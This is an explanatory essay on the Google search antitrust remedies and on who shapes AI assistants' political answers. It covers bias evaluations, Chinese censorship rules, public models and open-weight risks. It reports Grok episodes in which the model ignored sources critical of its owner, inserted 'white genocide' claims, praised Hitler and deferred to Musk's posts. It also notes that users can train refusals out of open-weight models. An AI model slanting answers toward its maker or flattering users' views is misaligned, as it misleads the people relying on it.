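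Google paid Apple, Samsung, phone networks and browser makers $26.3 billion in 2021 to make it the exclusive default search engine, according to Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*. The deals covered about half of all American searches. More searches gave Google more data to improve its results and more advertising income to help pay for the next deals, while rivals had too few searches to learn from. Mehta wrote that Google had also succeeded by hiring well, continuing to innovate and building the best search engine.

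Judge Mehta still had to choose a remedy, and by the time he held hearings on it in 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots such as ChatGPT things they used to search for. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta (2025) wrote in *United States v. Google LLC*, his decision of 2 September. No witness at the original trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines.

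Mehta concluded from this that AI companies had a better chance of challenging Google than any traditional search company had had in years, so he could be restrained. But he also concluded that Google might extend its dominance of search into AI, so the remedy had to cover Gemini.

Mehta found the AI business "highly competitive", citing new entrants, plentiful capital and constant changes in who had the best model. The same findings include OpenAI's own estimate that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, which alone would add 7,225 points to the index. He evidently judged competition by how fast the market was changing rather than by market shares. ChatGPT did lose ground on several measures the next year, which partly supports his view, but much of that ground went to Google.

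The decision required Google to do several things for six years:

- It may not make exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It can't make a phone maker take Gemini in order to get Google's app store, tie payments for one of these products to another, pay for a placement lasting more than a year, or stop a partner from also offering a rival assistant.
- It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use its results.
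- It must also supply those competitors with search results and advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own systems.

Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, or to keep the sale of Android as a possible later penalty, because Google hadn't used either product to impose the illegal restraints. He let Google keep paying for default placement, as long as the deals aren't exclusive, because he feared that a ban would badly hurt browser makers, phone makers and their customers. He also rejected proposals to show users a screen for choosing a search engine and to give publishers more say over how Google uses their content.

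The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains it. The Justice Department wanted the judgment to cover every Google product that uses generative AI, including photo storage and email. Judge Mehta limited it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. A qualified competitor must protect the data it receives from Google, pose no risk to national security and show each year that it still plans to compete. Mehta expected OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant, to meet that last requirement easily, so it could receive Google's data.

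Kshirsagar doubts that the data will help much. Competitors get a snapshot, while Google keeps learning from new searches every day.

### The appeals and the Siri deal

Most of the judgment took effect in February 2026, but both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and 38 state attorneys general want Google barred from paying to be the default and forced to sell Chrome. The states argue that without a ban on default payments, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

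The appeal was undecided as of early December 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December. Observers had previously expected it in 2027.

In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025), the legal scholar Douglas Melamed mostly approves of Mehta's remedy as one that fits the wrong, and he thinks Mehta was right not to order a breakup. On this view, a court should end the illegal conduct and take away what the company gained from it, but shouldn't redesign an industry because the company is large. The Reason Foundation, which favours free markets, would go further and say that ChatGPT did more for competition in search than five years of litigation.

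Ramzanali and Thayer, two technology policy specialists, filed a brief in August 2026 arguing that Google's search monopoly paid for its AI. Google used its search profits to hire researchers and buy the laboratory DeepMind, and it put AI Overviews above its search results to get people to use its models. By their figures, overviews appeared on 43% of Google searches in May 2026, though PPC Land notes that another firm found them on only 18% of American searches in June. Gemini reached a billion monthly users five days after OpenAI announced the same milestone for ChatGPT. Google is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it earns money even when people choose a rival.

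Ramzanali and Thayer compare Google to the only supermarket in a town. If the supermarket starts selling pet food, it gains competitors in pet food, but it's still the only supermarket. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that Google's rivals in AI excuse its monopoly in search. It works less well against Mehta, who expected the AI companies to move into search and compete with Google there.

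Their most striking example is Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones. In January 2026, four months after Mehta allowed default payments to continue, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power it. Ramzanali and Thayer call this the same tactic with the same partner, but in this deal Apple pays Google. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) puts Apple's price for Gemini at $1 billion, while Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year to be the default search engine. The Project, which campaigns against monopolies, infers that Google is in effect subsidising Apple's choice of Gemini. That's possible, but Apple may instead have chosen Gemini because it thought it was the best model.

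Google's payments to Samsung are a closer parallel. The Project alleges that Google pays "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones.

The Project also says that Gemini's share of the chatbot market has quadrupled, from 7% to nearly 30%. The 7% matches OpenAI's own estimate in Mehta's findings, and the 30% resembles counts of users or website visits. By Graphite's count of sessions, Gemini still had less than 10% in September. Even if the growth is as fast as the Project believes, it could mean that Google is using its position to take over a second market, or that a strong competitor arrived just as OpenAI was becoming the sole gatekeeper. Both could be true, and a ban on default payments would address the first without removing Gemini from the market.

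A breakup looks unlikely for now. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American authorities have tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time, most recently in a separate case over Google's advertising business.

### Britain and the European Union

The American case required proof that Google had broken the law, and the remedy had to fit the offence. British and European authorities can also set rules for a dominant company without first proving an offence. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had warned that a few established technology firms "could profoundly shape" markets for foundation models, leaving customers with less choice and higher prices. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose such rules. The designation included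 AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant.

In January 2026 the British authority proposed that publishers should be able to keep their pages out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from ordinary search. Mehta had refused to order something similar because it had nothing to do with the default contracts, a connection the authority didn't need. The proposal would give publishers some bargaining power over the visits they are losing, but it wouldn't give users another assistant.

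The European Commission has taken up both problems. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content in its AI summaries without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. It opened another that month into Meta's rules on rival assistants in WhatsApp. In January 2026 it began proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms, to specify how Google must give competing assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

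The Android proceedings deal with a problem that a ban on exclusive contracts can't fix. Mehta's findings describe Motorola's agreement to install Perplexity, a small rival assistant, on its new phones. But Perplexity isn't on the home screen, and users can't start it by saying its name.

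## Who decides what an assistant says: companies, governments or the public

Someone who can easily switch from ChatGPT to Claude still gets answers that a company has shaped. A developer can bring in a viewpoint, deliberately or not, at four points:

- It chooses the training data. For its September 2026 models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.
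- It trains the model on feedback, rewarding the kinds of answers that human reviewers or other models rate highly.
- It writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation.
- It decides how the assistant searches the web and which sources it favours.

A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while changing what a model learned in training takes far longer. Web search may also affect answers more than people expect. In tests Anthropic reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the American midterms, so the answers depended heavily on which pages came up. OpenAI has chosen some election sources for all ChatGPT users. American voting information comes from the non-profit Democracy Works and live vote counts come from the Associated Press, and few people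 would object to either source.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company's instructions take priority over those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions take priority over users'. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT should be objective by default on political questions and shouldn't hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* quotes a rule that the model shouldn't dodge a subject if doing so across many conversations "may shut out some viewpoints from public life". LeCun has a similar worry about several companies, including OpenAI.

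Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*, which it uses in training and treats as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Anthropic wants Claude, like a judge or a civil servant, to give balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it.

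Both companies test for political bias. OpenAI's test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The angriest liberal question about immigration refers to "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart describes an invasion. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Two older models scored 0.138 and 0.107 in the worst case, and GPT-5 improved on its predecessors by about 30%. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

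OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often political answers are biased. Even at that rate, a billion responses could include almost 100,000 biased ones.

An Ars Technica article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and is really trying to stop certain behaviours, such as echoing a user's anger. The five faults OpenAI tests for amount to a working definition, so this criticism is a little harsh. But only one of them, covering one side of an issue, directly affects what people learn, and OpenAI left web search out of the test.

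Anthropic tests whether its models treat opposing political perspectives evenly, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing perspectives, and a Claude model checks whether both received answers of similar depth and quality. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came mainly from fairer handling of requests for humorous political stories and persuasive writing.

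Each company is grading its own work with its own model, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have rigged the results. In its November 2025 comparison, reported by Fortune (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Grok 4 scored 96%, both ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, it and Anthropic's own grader disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

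Even if its assistant scored perfectly on a test of balance, a company would still have the power to decide which questions have two sides, because the test covers only questions that someone has already classed as contested. An assistant would mislead people if it gave equal time to the idea that vaccines cause autism, but it would leave out the views of serious economists if it gave only one answer on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. OpenAI drew its test topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from well-known cultural disputes, so it could easily have missed a disagreement that neither party raises or that matters mostly in Kashmir or Catalonia.

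OpenAI has also asked members of the public to rank four possible answers to a prompt and compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec. OpenAI can use the comparison to find where its rules differ from people's preferences, but it still decides whether to change the rules.

### American conservatives and Grok

In early 2023, American conservatives accused ChatGPT of liberal bias, and OpenAI responded by publishing guidance for its human reviewers, as The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* recounts. The critics argue that a small and mostly liberal group of people trains models on journalism and academic writing that lean left, then rewards the answers that fit its own politics. As a result, they say, the assistant presents progressive opinions as neutral facts and lectures anyone who disagrees. Apart from the politics, this is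 much the same as LeCun's complaint about a few companies' biases reaching everybody.

There is decent evidence that assistants have a political slant. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 conversational models 11 political questionnaires, and most of the results were left of centre. Models that hadn't yet had feedback training scored nearer the middle. This suggests that the feedback introduces the slant, although those earlier models' answers were often incoherent.

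Questionnaires are also an odd way to test an assistant, because few users ask one to tick boxes. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' written answers to 30 political questions. The participants thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats often agreed. This makes it hard to dismiss the complaint as conservative touchiness, though a perceived slant isn't necessarily a mistake, since a true answer can favour one party. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

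Elon Musk offers Grok, made by xAI, as the alternative, and has described his aim as a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Several episodes in 2025 raised the question of whose truth it was seeking:

- In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed it.
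- In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about, in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts.
- In July, after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI apologised and removed the instruction.
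- Days later, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI attributed this to the model trying to match its maker's views, and changed the prompt again.

*The New York Times* put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. A company can evidently steer its assistant's answers, but not very precisely.

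Anthropic gave Grok 4 its 96% score four months after the July episodes. The score doesn't contradict the episodes, because testing a model with paired requests won't necessarily show how a product on X behaves with a different prompt and live search. Outsiders caught these changes partly because Grok posts in public and partly because the changes were crude. A slight shift in emphasis across millions of private conversations would be much harder to notice, and if it were made through feedback training, publishing the system prompt wouldn't reveal it.

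### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be "neutral" and "nonpartisan", without favouring what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters of the order point to incidents such as one in 2024, when Google's image generator depicted the American founders as people of other races.

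The White House budget office issued instructions for applying the order in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts and ask vendors for documents about the model, its acceptable uses and how users can report bad answers. This approach is milder than the order's title suggests, because it relies more on disclosure than on a government score for neutrality.

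The order doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public, and any customer may choose what to buy. Critics object that this customer is also the government, and that it defined neutrality with an example drawn only from its opponents' beliefs. A later administration could keep the same wording but replace the example with a conservative belief. Companies would also prefer to maintain one model for the government and everyone else, so a purchasing rule could change the answers that ordinary users get.

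The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that something like this is already happening, citing training that rewards Claude for answers that respect "traditional values and institutions". OpenAI has also changed what it says publicly. In January 2025 it deleted a reference to models being "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). By October it was announcing that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but also with companies correcting a slant that Westwood and his colleagues had just measured.

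### China's rules

China's government controls assistants offered to the public much more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might subvert state power or damage national unity. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

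A 2024 technical standard sets numerical requirements for the assessment. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but no more than 5% of those on a second list, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. The assistant therefore has to discuss China in an acceptable way rather than avoid the subject.

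For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. Users can see a refusal more easily than they can tell that a short answer has left out awkward information.

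Downloading a model doesn't by itself remove its censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) found censorship in DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model even when it ran locally, so some of it must be in the trained parameters. But anyone who has the parameters can change them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 300 topics censored in China, and reported that the new version answered questions the original avoided. This is probably the best practical example for LeCun's side, because nobody outside OpenAI could do the same to ChatGPT. Users of the retrained model still had to trust Perplexity's idea of an uncensored answer.

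### How Project Tapestry is meant to work

LeCun argues in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* that permission to download models is not enough: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." The Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Tapestry in April 2026, with LeCun as chief science advisor.

Each partner starts with a copy of the same model and trains it on data kept on its own computers. The partner then sends only the changed parameters to a central system, which merges them with everyone else's (the simplest way is averaging) and returns an improved model for the next round. Partners can also contribute less sensitive data to a common collection. At the end, each may adapt the shared model into a version it fully owns.

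On 1 September 2026 the project finished its first trial, in which organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained models at four sites without moving their training data. Training continued when a site lost its connection. For the same total amount of training, merging half as often made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had better hardware than the Australian one, finished its data first and took in only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Pooling computers therefore doesn't give partners equal influence, and a country with slow machines could contribute data that reflects its culture but have little effect on the shared model.

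LeCun relies on adapting a shared model to produce variety, and the most important result casts doubt on that step. When researchers gave a model further training on culturally specific material, its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use didn't change significantly. If that holds for larger models, a hundred national versions of one model could answer a values questionnaire differently and still give much the same advice. The AI Alliance published the result prominently and made closing the gap between survey answers and behaviour a goal for the autumn. The result is early, but for now it is evidence against the claim that adapting a shared model will produce anything like a varied press.

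The Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a leading one in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find enough money, computing power and data. At VivaTech, LeCun was asked when Tapestry would happen. He told the audience "It's happening now", French Tech Journal reported, and pointed to national models in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. But the makers of those models built them separately.

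### Apertus and the case for public AI

Switzerland built a public AI model, Apertus, without a global consortium. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with roughly 40% of the data not in English. They published the parameters, the code and enough about the data for others to reconstruct the training set.

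Advocates of public AI, such as the security expert Bruce Schneier, argue that societies shouldn't depend entirely on companies for something so close to public infrastructure. A public model doesn't have to sell advertisements or please investors, and citizens can hold its funders to account. It also gives people something to compare commercial assistants with, just as a public broadcaster can act as a check on private ones. Outsiders can search Apertus's training data for the source of a slant, which they can't do with ChatGPT or most open-weight models.

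Its makers still had to decide how it should handle controversial questions. They wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of principles that draws on Swiss traditions of consensus and neutrality. The charter is as much an editorial choice as the Model Spec, though it may suit the Swiss well.

Cost is a serious obstacle. India's government awarded the BharatGen consortium $112 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. That is near the bottom of the range Kshirsagar gave for training a single leading model, and BharatGen has to pay for speech and document models too. According to India's Department of Science and Technology, its text model Param-1 has 2.9 billion parameters, and more than a third of its training data is Indian content. Param-1 may be useful for Indian languages, but it's tiny by commercial standards. Apertus, with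 up to 70 billion parameters, did well against other fully open models but wasn't close to the best commercial assistants of 2025.

Quality matters because, as LeCun says, people will use the best system available. Apertus also lacks the default placement that helps Gemini. A public model can still reach people indirectly if schools, libraries, newspapers or local companies build it into their own services. For a public body, this could be more realistic than competing with ChatGPT for a billion people.

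Governments can also abuse a public model. In his UN speech, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun listed the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Vietnam among the countries with participants in Tapestry. All three restrict political speech. When such a government gets a strong model that it can align with its own priorities, "sovereignty" may mean its control over what citizens read. It could already do this by adapting a Chinese open-weight model, so Tapestry wouldn't create the danger, but LeCun's argument conflates a country's independence with its people's freedom. Independent governance and published data, as with Apertus, offer some protection where the courts and the press are already free.

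### The safety objection to open weights

Once developers publish a model's parameters, they can't take them back or watch how people use them, and users can train away the model's refusals. This mattered less when models were weak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring and restricted access to prevent abuse, and neither would work on a copy that a criminal runs on their own hardware.

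LeCun replies that people exaggerate such dangers and that society adapts. At VivaTech, he said that email brought spam and scams and, in French Tech Journal's paraphrase, "we fixed those too". He considers it arrogant to think that only a few companies are fit to control AI, and he accuses firms like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. Firms that sell closed models would gain from fewer open rivals, but their motives don't reduce the risk.

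He also argues that language models spread existing knowledge and don't create it, so he compares them to the printing press. But in the UN speech he accepted that models "can invent new things a little bit" in mathematics and coding, because a computer can check the results. Finding and exploiting security flaws is largely a coding problem with checkable results, so this exception covers one of the main dangers he dismisses.

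Apertus and Param-1 are too weak for this objection to matter much. But Tapestry's partners hope to match or beat the best closed models, and publishing the parameters will become riskier as they get closer. They could hold back each new version for some months while software makers use it to find and fix flaws, but their public model would then always be somewhat behind the closed assistants.
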